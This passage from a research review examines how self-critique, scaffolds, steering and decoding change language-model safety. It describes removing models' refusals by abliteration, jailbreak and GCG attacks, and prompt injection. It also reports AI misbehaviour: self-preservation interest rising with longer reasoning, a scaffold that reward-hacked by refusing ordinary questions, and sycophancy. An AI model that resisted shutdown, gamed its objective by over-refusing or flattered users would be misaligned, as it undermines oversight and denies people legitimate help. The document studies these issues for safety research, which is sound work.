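Later work found the same ability in much smaller models. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, tested seven models with 355 million to 70 billion weights. When instructed, all the models with at least 3.8 billion weights became less biased, while one with 1 billion got worse. The researchers put the threshold at 3.8 billion, but they tested nothing between those two sizes and compared models from different families, so the results can't establish a threshold. The 3.8-billion model, Microsoft's Phi-3, had been through safety fine-tuning. On one set of stereotype questions, it beat all three Llama 2 models, including one about 18 times its size, which suggests that good fine-tuning can make up for a lack of size.

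The Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters became more biased on every test when instructed to give a biased answer. Their training in following instructions evidently did not make them reject bad ones.

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the Constitutional AI procedure on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The model was trained first on its own revisions, then in a second stage in which OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o chose the better of two responses. The two stages together reduced the success rate of attacks from 71% to 42% and lowered a score for conversational quality by 9.8%. Because of GPT-4o's role, the improvement can't be attributed to self-criticism alone. The final model sometimes kept repeating its closing pleasantries, which Zhang traced to revisions that ended in strings of repeated emojis. Training on bad revisions can therefore give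 a model a lasting flaw, whereas a bad revision in a scaffold affects only one answer.

### Four models with their refusals removed

These studies leave open whether a loop can restore a disposition that a model has lost. Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested this with four models of 7 to 9 billion weights: Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5, and R1-Llama, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built by further training a pretrained-only Llama 3.1. They first removed the models' refusals through abliteration, which finds the direction in a model's activations associated with refusal and takes it out.

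They then gave each model 90 harmful prompts from the HarmBench benchmark, 15 in each of six categories, and ran one round of critique and revision. In the critique prompt, they asked the model whether its answer was harmful, unethical, dangerous or illegal, and invited it to recommend a refusal. In the revision prompt, they told it to refuse politely if the question itself was harmful.

Both Llama-based models became much less harmful, and R1-Llama stopped giving harmful answers in several categories. Gemma and Qwen improved little, mainly because their critiques often missed the harm. Some critiques even suggested improvements to the harmful answer, which could have made it more dangerous. Llama 3.1 more often identified the harm but failed to remove it, adding warnings instead. R1-Llama's occasional failures were of both kinds.

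Gemma and Qwen had not simply lost the ability to recognise harm. Chacón Menke and Phan gave all four models SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, and a test that asks whether someone's everyday conduct is wrong, on which guessing scores about 50%. Each cell gives the score before and after abliteration:

| Model | Illegal activities, multiple choice | Everyday conduct | Effect of self-critique |
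|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama | 77.8% → 77.4% | 56.8% → 56.2% | Largest reduction in harm |
| Llama 3.1 | 86.0% → 83.8% | 60.2% → 59.4% | Large reduction |
| Gemma 2 | 88.6% → 81.3% | 73.7% → 71.8% | Limited |
| Qwen2.5 | 89.8% → 82.1% | 73.7% → 53.7% | Limited |

R1-Llama corrected itself best, but after abliteration it scored lowest of the four models in six of SafetyBench's seven categories, including illegal activities. How well a model identifies the harmful option among several is therefore a poor guide to whether it will find harm in its own answer.

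A multiple-choice question makes it clear that safety is at issue and includes the correct answer among the options. In an open critique, the model has to raise the objection itself, and it may instead treat the task as ordinary editing, which would explain the suggestions for improving harmful answers. After abliteration, Qwen almost always answered "no" when asked whether a situation was wrong, but it still did well when choosing among options.

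Chacón Menke and Phan conclude that the models have the safety knowledge and that better prompts might bring it out. An operator could go further and skip the model's open critique. A program would ask the model a multiple-choice question about its answer and print a stock refusal if the model chose "harmful". This would turn the loop into a filter. It would use Gemma and Qwen's remaining ability to recognize harm, but it could only suppress harmful answers.

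*Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025) describes a similar scaffold. Every 32 tokens, the program checks whether the model itself classifies the text so far as harmful. If it does, the program returns to the last safe point and continues from there. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with their refusals intact, both separated harmful from harmless text sharply. Qwen's poor critiques after abliteration may therefore come more from the damage abliteration caused, or from the open-ended question, than from a general weakness in the model.

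The damage from abliteration is the main difficulty in interpreting the experiment. It lowered Qwen's scores by 20 points on everyday conduct and 9 on school mathematics, but hardly affected the Llama-based models. Chacón Menke and Phan suggest that in Gemma and Qwen it cut the connection between understanding morality and applying it. This explanation fits Qwen better than Gemma, which lost only two points on everyday conduct but still critiqued badly. Gemma also ran without the opening instruction that cast the other models as ethical evaluators.

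The sample is also small. If a model gives no harmful answers to 15 prompts, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 18%. The two successful models share the same pretraining, so their successes are not independent. And because the revision prompt also told the models to refuse harmful questions, a model could succeed without a useful critique. A run with the revision prompt alone would have shown how much the critique contributed.

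### What changes inside the model

*Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens inside a model when it corrects itself. The researchers told Mistral-7B, which had no safety fine-tuning, to be unbiased or non-toxic, and repeated the instruction over several rounds. They trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic text and used it to measure how far the model's hidden states (the activations at each layer) were from the direction the classifier associated with non-toxic text. The output became clearly less toxic, but the hidden states barely moved. Their average distance in the later layers was about 1.03 at worst and 0.98 at best, on a scale from 0 to 2.

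Liu and colleagues also read the answers to 300 prompts. In 87% of cases, the model kept the toxic phrase and added harmless text after it. One prompt led to a news item about a footballer suspended for calling her opponents "a bunch of cowards". The second version added that many people had found the remark insensitive, and the third added a sentence about its effect on the team, but both kept the insult. The researchers propose that moral self-correction is superficial because the instruction gives the model a shortcut to a more acceptable answer without making it recognise what was wrong.

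The outputs provide stronger evidence than the hidden states. When the researchers put the correct answer into the instruction, the model got every question right but its hidden states still registered bias, so that measure is a poor guide to behaviour. A model may also need to represent a stereotype in order to avoid it. The repeated insult, by contrast, is in the text the user reads, although deleting it from a news report would also delete the fact being reported.

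Liu and colleagues also found that correction works best when the right answer already ranks high among the model's options, as the theory of coverage would suggest, though the tendency is weak. On questions about age stereotypes with three options, the right answer had an average rank of 2.46 when correction succeeded and 2.79 when it failed. When correction succeeded, the right answer had often started in second or third place, so the instruction could overturn the model's preference when there were only a few options to choose from, which is not the case for open-ended answers.

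*Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same group, directly tested whether Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and R1-Llama could identify their own improvements. After a model had revised a toxic text several times, the researchers showed it two of its versions and asked which was less toxic. The models chose correctly less often than they had reduced toxicity, so a model can improve a text without being able to identify the improvement. The test may be too demanding, though, since two versions from the same series sometimes hardly differ.

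The same study compared a model's own corrections with revisions guided by feedback from a larger DeepSeek model. In Mistral, a general instruction reduced the toxicity score from 0.053 to 0.043, and outside feedback reduced it to 0.022. On questions about age, accuracy rose from 58.6% to 87.0% with the instruction and to 98.8% with feedback. These scores suggest that a model that struggles to notice problems in its own answers can still fix them when an outside critic points them out. Liu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that models make poor use of feedback, partly because removing it from the prompt barely changed the hidden states in the toxicity test.

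*On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) examines why correction works if it is superficial. Performance improved over successive rounds and then levelled off. Questions about social bias reached their best score after one round, while removing toxicity took about six. The paper attributes this to the instruction activating a moral concept in the model, which reduces its uncertainty until its answers stop changing. For an operator, extra rounds are therefore safe but soon stop helping.

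The model followed the latest instruction, and earlier corrections did not accumulate into a lasting change. When the researchers inserted an immoral instruction in the second, fifth or eighth round, the hidden states immediately became more toxic, regardless of what had come before.

Users read the output and not the hidden states, so a superficial correction may be enough for someone who only wants a safe answer, provided the operator controls the instructions and the answer is a refusal or one of a few options. It is less reliable where attackers can insert instructions, since earlier corrections gave no protection against the next bad instruction. It also fails where the fault is still visible in the answer, as when Llama 3.1 attached warnings to usable instructions.

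### Errors a model misses in its own text

When a model leaves an error uncorrected, it may be unable to correct it, or it may be able to and not do so. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these by placing the same error in two positions. In one test the user's message contained the mistake, for example that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, Tsui inserted it into the model's own unfinished reply and let the model continue. The blind spot is

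1 − (share corrected in the model's own text / share corrected in the user's text)

A model that corrects 80% of the user's errors and 28% of the same errors in its own text has a blind spot of 65%, which is the relative drop in its correction rate. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason before answering. The errors ranged from trivial slips to multi-step mathematics. Among Anthropic's commercial models, the blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

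Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Qwen3-32B with its reasoning switched off got the right answer 4.5% of the time after an error in its own text, and 79.3% of the time when "Wait" was added, so it clearly had the knowledge to correct itself. Tsui traces the problem to fine-tuning. Ordinary training examples are polished answers that almost never contain a correction. The training data for reasoning models contain many, and those models had little or no blind spot. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 examples with corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

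The size of these effects depends on which errors are planted. When Tsui presented models' real errors as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. That is a lower bound on the errors they could catch, but it suggests that much of the time a model that makes a mistake also misses it when it is presented as someone else's. The benchmark also contains only wrong answers, so its figures do not show how often "Wait" would lead a model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) also treats self-correction as a suppressed ability, but suppression explains at most part of why models fail to correct their own errors.

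The blind spot does not explain why Gemma and Qwen failed to correct harmful answers. Chacón Menke and Phan put each answer into a new prompt, as though someone else had written it, and explicitly asked for a critique, which by Tsui's account should make correction easier. Tsui also found a blind spot on trivial errors of 83% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and only 18% for Qwen2.5-7B, although Llama was better than Qwen at correcting harmful answers. Catching arithmetic slips and objecting to harmful answers appear to be separate abilities that need separate tests.

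A loop also needs a way to decide whether to keep a revision. *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) examined revisions that models made under the influence of other models' answers, and found no reliable way to separate changes for the worse from changes for the better. A rule based on the model's confidence could catch 95% of the bad revisions only by blocking most of the good ones. A classifier that used the model's stated reasons for the change did no better than chance. The questions had right and wrong answers, so a program could at least check the results afterwards. An operator who asks a model for less flattery usually has no such check, and the same model judges its own revision.

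### Whether longer reasoning helps

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, so they can criticise a plan before carrying it out. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) varied the length of this thinking between 100 and 16,000 tokens in a dozen open models. If a model stopped early, they added "Wait" to make it continue.

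The word that helped models correct wrong sums made almost no difference to how they handled harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of these requests at every length.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) offer an explanation in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* They trained a small classifier on the internal state of several open reasoning models before any visible thinking. It predicted whether the model would refuse with about 88% accuracy, weighting refusals and compliance equally. The outcome rarely changed after the first 20% of the thinking, and about 74% of the passages that read like deliberation came when the model was already committed to refusing or complying. These results suggest that the thinking mostly carries out a disposition already settled by training, though the classifier's errors mean that thinking may sometimes change the outcome.

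Longer thinking did help against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document the model is processing. QwQ-32B, another Qwen model, ignored about 35% of such instructions with the shortest thinking and 75% with the longest. Wu and colleagues attribute this mainly to their prompt, which told the models not to follow instructions found in the document. Extra thinking gave the model more opportunity to apply that rule. It had no such explicit rule for harmful requests, which the researchers suggest are also more ambiguous. Explicit rules may be why R1-Llama did so well in the self-critique loop, where the prompts specified what to look for and when to refuse, although its different training could also be the reason.

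More thinking can also do harm. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in self-preservation when it reasoned for longer, and suggests that extra reasoning may amplify flaws particular to a model. The thinking can also contain dangerous material. When Wu and colleagues judged the thinking instead of the final answer, safety on harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% as the thinking grew longer. Every token is another chance for unsafe content. If each carried a risk of one in 10,000, the chance of at least one unsafe token would be 1% in 100 tokens and 80% in 16,000.

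How much this matters depends on who can read the thinking. Many commercial providers hide it, but Wu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes extract it. They also warn that a model that uses tools while thinking may act on an unsafe step before it reaches an answer. A self-critique loop has a similar weakness because its first draft may contain the instructions that the final answer withholds.

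## The same scaffold on six commercial and open models

The self-critique experiments each used their own models, prompts and scoring, so their results don't show how much the underlying model matters. Measuring that requires testing several models with the same scaffold and questions. Gringras (2026) did this in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, using the February 2026 versions of six leading models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2.

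### How the comparison worked

Gringras publicly registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. The study produced 60,112 scored answers on four benchmarks. BBQ has 800 questions about social bias, like the one about the grandfather and grandson booking a taxi. The passage contains the answer in about half of them, and in the rest it gives no clue, so the right choice is "unknown". TruthfulQA has 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. In a set of 500 sycophancy questions, a user expresses an opinion, and the model passes if it chooses an answer that doesn't simply cater to it. The fourth benchmark combines XSTest with the similar OR-Bench, and has 375 harmless requests that the model should answer and 125 harmful ones that it should refuse. A Gemini model judged the responses to these requests.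 The other three benchmarks are multiple choice, so a program could read off the answers.

The models answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools such as a calculator. In map-reduce, it splits the question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results. In the critic scaffold, the only one aimed at safety, the model checks its answer once for anything unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false and can then revise it.

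### What the critic changed

When the models answered directly, 75.9% of their answers were safe. The critic lowered this by 0.8 points, as did ReAct. Gringras had decided in advance to treat differences of less than 2 points as negligible, and by that standard neither scaffold made a difference on average. For individual models, the effects were larger:

| Model | Safe answers, direct use | Change with critic (points) | Change with map-reduce (points) |
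|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −0.2 | +0.8 |

Gemini's figures leave out sycophancy, on which the other models scored lowest, because an older Gemini model had answered those questions by mistake.

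The effect also varied by benchmark. The critic raised scores by 2.1 points on sycophancy and 4.1 on TruthfulQA, barely changed refusals, and lowered BBQ scores by about 7.5 points. Without BBQ, the critic would have raised the average score by about 2.3 points, so whether it looks helpful or harmful depends on which benchmarks are included.

The loss on BBQ came entirely from questions that the passage does answer. Accuracy on those fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, while accuracy on the unanswerable ones rose from 96.8% to 98.6%. After the critic's review for bias, the models more often answered "unknown", a stock reply like a refusal, even when the passage stated the answer.

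On TruthfulQA, the critic led models to specific correct answers. But those answers were already among the options, so the improvement may not carry over to open-ended advice.

In a separate experiment, Gringras tested whether the wording of the review mattered more than the extra steps. The models answered 300 questions from each of BBQ and TruthfulQA through a chain of four calls. The number of calls stayed the same, but the prompts varied in how forcefully they told the model to look for bias (on BBQ) or misconceptions (on TruthfulQA). With the mildest wording, no model's accuracy on BBQ changed by more than 4 points. The most forceful wording had much larger effects:

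| Model | BBQ, direct → forceful bias review | TruthfulQA, direct → forceful misconception review |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.0% → 87.7% | 69.0% → 87.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 91.3% → 79.0% | 79.7% → 91.7% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 88.7% → 66.7% | 83.7% → 90.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% → 79.7% | 90.7% → 93.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% → 89.7% | 92.7% → 97.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96.3% → 94.0% | 98.3% → 98.7% |

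All six models got worse on BBQ and better on TruthfulQA. On BBQ questions with an answer in the passage, the share of "unknown" replies rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. Gringras did not apply the planned statistical tests to this experiment, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

Overcorrection of this kind may be fixable. In a trial with DeepSeek on 150 questions, Gringras tested a bias checker with and without an adjudicator. The adjudicator was another copy of the model that could overrule the checker. It reversed 26 of the checker's 29 wrong corrections and introduced no new errors. Accuracy was 88.7% with the adjudicator and 80.7% without it, although the two runs may have differed in other ways.

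### Do weaker models gain more?

A model's overall safety score is a poor guide to how a critic will affect it. Llama 4 had the lowest starting score and gained the most, which fits the idea that a critic has more mistakes to fix in a weak model. But Mistral and GPT-5.2 started only about 6 points higher and lost 3.9 points each, while the two strongest models changed little. DeepSeek's average hardly moved because it gained 9.7 points on TruthfulQA and lost 9.6 on BBQ.

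The idea holds up better when each kind of fault is considered separately. In the misconception reviews, models that started lower on TruthfulQA generally gained more, with gains ranging from 18.7 points for Llama 4 to 0.4 for Opus 4.6. Most of that pattern arises because the weaker models had more errors to correct. They were not consistently better at correcting them. Llama 4's errors fell by about 60%, but so did those of Gemini, one of the strongest models, while GPT-5.2's fell by about a third.

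On BBQ, the size of the loss depended on how readily each model gave up a correct answer. The six models started within 8 points of each other, but their losses ranged from 2.3 to 22 points. On questions with an answer in the passage, Mistral lost 44 points, DeepSeek 28 and GPT-5.2 about 27. An operator could not have predicted these large losses, or the much smaller ones from Llama 4, which had started at about the same level, from the starting scores or the scaffold's design. The operator would have had to run the critic on questions that each model already answered correctly and count how many answers became wrong.

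### When a scaffold changes the question

Map-reduce lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points, or one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. The largest fall was on TruthfulQA, where accuracy dropped from 83.5% to 64.2%.

Much of this fall is an artefact of the test. When the model split a question into parts, it usually left out the answer options. Gringras traced 150 questions through the scaffold and found that 75 of them included options, but only 8 of the 423 prompts for the separate parts did. The model therefore answered those parts as open questions and had to match the results to the original options in the last step.

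To see how much this mattered, Gringras put the options back into every prompt for 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none of it for Llama 4. The new prompts also told the model to consider the options, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of losing the options from the effect of reasoning about a question in pieces. People who ask a chatbot for advice rarely supply a list of possible answers, so this problem would often not arise in ordinary use.

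On sycophancy, the average barely changed, but two models moved sharply in opposite directions. Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion in 32.2% of answers, down from 49.0%, while Llama 4 did so in 29.8%, up from 11.0%.

Gringras suggests that Llama 4 may have become less sycophantic because the scaffold often hid what the user wanted to hear. The user's message includes details such as political views, which the models sometimes kept when they split up the question. Llama 4 resisted the user's opinion 12.4% of the time when it kept such details and 35.8% of the time when it did not. For Opus 4.6, the figures were 18.7% and 46.0%. Opus 4.6 kept such details in half of its answers, while Llama 4 did so in only a quarter.

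This explanation is tentative because Gringras found the pattern after collecting the results, and because the last step always gave the model the user's full message again. If the explanation is right, operators could try to get the same benefit deliberately by removing the user's opinion before the model answers.

### How format and scoring affect the results

Because of the lost options, Gringras examined how much question format alone matters. Five of the models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. In open-ended form, scores were 4.8 points higher on BBQ, 5.7 higher on TruthfulQA and 19.6 higher on sycophancy. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, they were 9.2 points lower. A program read the multiple-choice answers and an AI model judged the open-ended ones, so these gaps reflect differences in grading as well as in the models' answers.

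The question format changed which model appeared least sycophantic. GPT-5.2 did best on multiple-choice questions, scoring 57.1% to Opus 4.6's 42.1% (higher is less sycophantic), but Opus 4.6 led on open-ended questions, 75.0% to 60.0%.

The critic's gains on sycophancy and TruthfulQA are smaller than these format gaps. The gains still count as evidence because the models answered in the same format with and without the critic. But if a scaffold also changes the form of the question or answer, as map-reduce did, the format change could account for most of its measured effect.

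Scoring programs can cause similar errors. Gringras checked five exploratory findings by comparing the results of a keyword-based refusal detector with those of an AI judge. The detector would have created, reversed or overstated four of the five. It found that intermediate steps leaked information in 39.3% of cases, while the judge found leaks in 4.4%. Another program looked for a single capital letter as the answer and sometimes mistook the "I" in "I can determine that" for an option. When Gringras fixed this error, the gap between two commercial agent frameworks fell from 48 points to 15.

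Gringras writes in *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a forum post about an earlier version of the study, that this mistake almost made it into the paper because the scores looked normal. The post also reports a format gap of 16.2 points on BBQ, compared with 4.8 in the October 2026 version. The open-ended score is 99.2% in both, but the multiple-choice score rose from 83.0% to 94.3%. One of the main figures therefore shrank by more than two-thirds between versions, even though the study was careful and had a registered plan.

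A claimed gain from a scaffold is therefore convincing only if the model answered the same questions with and without the scaffold, in the same format and under the same scoring. Many of the gains in earlier sections were measured with only one scoring method, and AlignBeam's gain looked much smaller under a second. Readers also need separate results for each model and each kind of fault. The critic's average effect was −0.8 points, but it made GPT-5.2 much worse at using information about people and made DeepSeek more truthful.

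Gringras tested plain default versions of the scaffolds, and the critic had only one round and no outside information. A tuned critic, or one that used a stronger model, might have done better. The benchmarks cover bias, flattery, misconceptions and refusals, but not graver risks such as deliberate deception or help with weapons. Claude Opus 4.6 helped build the testing software, which may have favoured that model in ways that are hard to detect. With Opus 4.6 excluded from the results, map-reduce still lowers scores by 5.6 points, but the critic's small average effect is no longer statistically significant.

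### Scaffolds found by automated search

If default scaffolds do little for safety, better-designed ones might do more. *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write scaffolds as Python programs. In each program, several copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, took on roles such as expert or critic and discussed the question. The search started from seven scaffolds designed by people and ran for 20 generations. In each generation, Claude made ten new scaffolds by modifying or merging earlier ones, favouring those that best combined ability with safety. The safety test used harmful requests that incorporated known methods of getting past a model's refusals, and a language model judged the responses against a list of principles.

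Rosser and Foerster report an average relative improvement in safety of 79.4%, or about 32 percentage points. They ran the search three times, each with a different test of ability. The best of the seven original scaffolds scored 40.8% on safety, and the scaffolds they selected scored 86.0%, 84.4% and 49.2%, which are relative increases of 111%, 107% and 21%. The smallest gain was only 8 percentage points.

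Two of the three safer scaffolds did worse on other tests. The one that scored 86.0% on safety scored 62.0% on a reading comprehension test, compared with 78.0% for the best original scaffold. The one that scored 84.4% on safety scored 76.0% on TruthfulQA, while all the original scaffolds scored above 85%. Rosser and Foerster used TruthfulQA to check that a scaffold was still helpful.

Another scaffold reached 95.2% on safety by refusing any question outside its own field, but its helpfulness score dropped to 49.6%. Rosser and Foerster call this reward hacking and excluded such scaffolds when they chose the best ones. They also tested scaffolds that an earlier project had evolved for ability alone, and these scored between 57% and 76% on safety. The search for safety may therefore account for less of the improvement than a comparison with 40.8% suggests.

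The experiment shows that a scaffold can make GPT-4o mini much harder to trick into harmful answers, but not whether the same scaffolds would help other models. The closest studies from 2026 ran new searches on other models instead of repeating this experiment.

In *EvoSafeHarness*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) searched for a separate scaffold for each of 15 pairings of a model with a field of use, such as managing files or handling money. The models worked as agents, acting through software tools. Each scaffold combined written rules with a program that could check and block actions. Before each test, a reviewing model that had not seen the test cases looked for rules that depended on accidental details, such as file names, and sent them back for revision.

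On new tasks, the success rate fell from 50.9% to 12.6% for harmful user requests and from 40.4% to 7.4% for attacks hidden in documents or messages. The agents' success rate on legitimate tasks fell only from 83.1% to 79.8%. Progent, an existing scaffold that Li and colleagues applied unchanged to every model, stopped about as many attacks but reduced success on legitimate tasks to 56.4%.

These results are much stronger than those of Gringras's critic, but the task is easier for a scaffold, which only has to block harmful actions. The scaffolds also differed between models in a way that fits Gringras's findings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed only light rules and two checks to stop every attack in one set of new tests, while GLM-5, a less safe model, needed more fixed barriers. Li and colleagues argue that a scaffold strict enough for one model will block too much for another.

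There is some evidence that a single scaffold can work across models. In *MoMHa*, Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026) used a small Claude model to search for scaffolds that were accurate, safe and cheap to run, then applied them unchanged to 12 models. On 8 of those models, the scaffolds beat all the alternatives on a combined score. Because the score also rewards accuracy and low cost, this doesn't show that all 8 models became safer.

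Mukherjee and Tanjim's safety measure gives equal weight to refusing dangerous requests and helping with harmless ones, so a scaffold that refused everything would score only 0.5. *SHE* (2026), another method that searches for safer scaffolds around a fixed model, also scores safety and usefulness separately. Mukherjee and Tanjim's search reached 0.781 on safety, versus 0.569 for a search that considered only accuracy. Tuning only the prompts reached 0.747, so most of that improvement may not require an elaborate scaffold.

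## Changing what training put in, then trying to correct it at inference

Gringras's six models differed in size, training data, fine-tuning and developer, so the comparison could not show which difference made a critic help one model and hurt another. Researchers can avoid this problem by training several models that are alike except for one ingredient, applying the same inference-time method to each, and comparing the results. If the method works much better on one model, the ingredient is probably the cause, since little else differs apart from chance variation between training runs. Pretraining takes a lot of compute, so most models built for these comparisons are small.

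### Toxic text in pretraining

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained a series of Olmo-1B models, each with about a billion weights, on the same amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a great deal of abuse. The 4chan share of the data ranged from zero to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They tested each model without any intervention, with a prompt asking for respectful and unbiased output, and with activation steering.

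The steering acted on attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. For each head, the researchers trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell toxic from harmless text using only that head's activations. They picked the 30 heads with the best probes and pushed those heads' activations away from toxicity at one of three strengths.

The table compares the model trained only on clean text with the one whose training data included 10% forum text. A program scored the toxicity of their output from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts. Cross-entropy loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text, so it shows how much an intervention damages the model's general language ability.

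| Pretraining data and intervention | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean, prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic, none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic, prompt | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
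| 10% toxic, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without any intervention, the model trained on forum text was more toxic than the clean model, but it was less toxic under each of the four interventions. On RealToxicityPrompts, for example, the prompt barely changed the clean model's toxicity but nearly halved the other model's.

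The most dramatic figure, 2.6, came with a large increase in perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step. Strong steering raised it from 13.5 to 17.8 for the clean model and from 13.7 to 25.3 for the model with toxic data. It is fairer to compare the two models at roughly similar losses. With weak steering, the model with toxic data had a loss of 2.65 and scored 16.3 on ToxiGen, better than the clean model with strong steering and a loss of 2.88. On RealToxicityPrompts, its score of 20.1 only matched the clean model's under medium steering, though again with a lower loss. The model with toxic data therefore has an advantage on both tests, but a much larger one on ToxiGen.

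The effect also appeared when Li and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead of steering. DPO fine-tunes a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. On ToxiGen, the clean model ended at 38.9 and the model with 10% toxic data at 27.5. Supervised fine-tuning showed the same pattern, but the difference was less than two points. For the model with toxic data, weak steering did better than DPO on ToxiGen but worse on RealToxicityPrompts (20.1 against 13.0), so neither changing the weights nor leaving them alone was better on both benchmarks.

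The researchers also attacked the models with GCG, a method that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request. Without steering, the attack worked at least 80% of the time on both models. Strong steering reduced the success rate to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the other. With 200 prompts, the 7.5-point difference between the models could easily be chance.

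### Why toxic data might make a model easier to correct

Li and colleagues attribute the result to overlap between the directions that stand for different concepts. The directions overlap because a network has to represent far more concepts than its activations have dimensions. Li and colleagues define a concept's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and any other concept's direction. The value is 0 if the direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. If the directions for toxicity and slang have a similarity of 0.8, pushing the activations ten units away from toxicity also pushes them eight units away from slang. At a similarity of 0.1, the side effect is one unit. A model that has seen little toxic text may have no separate direction for toxicity, and steering then has large side effects.

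They tested this in a tiny transformer with four-dimensional activations that had to store 12 patterns. When some patterns were rare in the training data, their directions overlapped heavily with those of other patterns. As the researchers added examples, the overlap fell to about the level of the common patterns.

The evidence from the language models is less direct. The probes were on average about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained on 25% forum text than in the clean one, and more heads had very accurate probes. Steering uses those heads. But the researchers measured entanglement only in the tiny transformer, and probe accuracy is a different measure. A probe might also become more accurate by learning to recognise the style of 4chan.

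Past 10% forum text, the steered models became more toxic again, although they stayed less toxic than the steered clean model. Li and colleagues don't explain why. One possibility is that toxic data makes toxicity both easier for the model to represent and more likely in its output, and that the second effect eventually outweighs the first.

These experiments were small. The researchers trained each model on 20 to 26 billion tokens and made only two copies of each, with different random seeds. Models trained on more forum text were also trained on more text in total. The researchers chose the 10% model for the main comparison because it did best on the same kind of test, which biases the comparison somewhat in its favour. On the MMLU knowledge test, where guessing scores 25%, the models scored 31% to 33%. Toxicity is easy to recognise, often from a few words. It is an open question whether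 training a larger model on more flattery would make it easier to steer away from flattery.

### Decoding that relies on what pretraining taught

Two studies from Carnegie Mellon University reach a similar conclusion with a different scaffold. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on several versions of the same web data. They gave every model the same kind of instruction tuning, which included refusals, and then fine-tuned each one on school mathematics. Harmless fine-tuning like this often weakens refusals, so it tests how well the safety training lasts.

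After it, harmful requests succeeded 38.8% of the time against the model pretrained on raw web data. Pretraining on only the safest text raised the rate to 43.8%. The rate fell to 33.6% when harmful text rewritten to explain its dangers was added, to 25.1% with the addition of example refusals, and to 20.0% with the addition of essays on why the requests were wrong. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model has to be trained on harmful material to learn how to respond to it.

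They also inserted a special marker at random points in harmful documents, so that the model learned to predict the marker in harmful contexts. Their decoding method, SafeBeam, is a beam search that uses this prediction instead of a separate classifier. For each possible extension of an unfinished response, SafeBeam checks the probability that the model would write the marker next. It discards the half of the extensions with the highest probabilities and keeps the most fluent of the rest.

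That makes SafeBeam a good test of how much an inference-time method depends on training. A small amount of unrelated fine-tuning on mathematics weakened the defense more when the model had learned the marker later. The attack success rate after fine-tuning was about 8% when the model had learned the marker during pretraining, and about 30% when it had learned the same marker only during instruction tuning.

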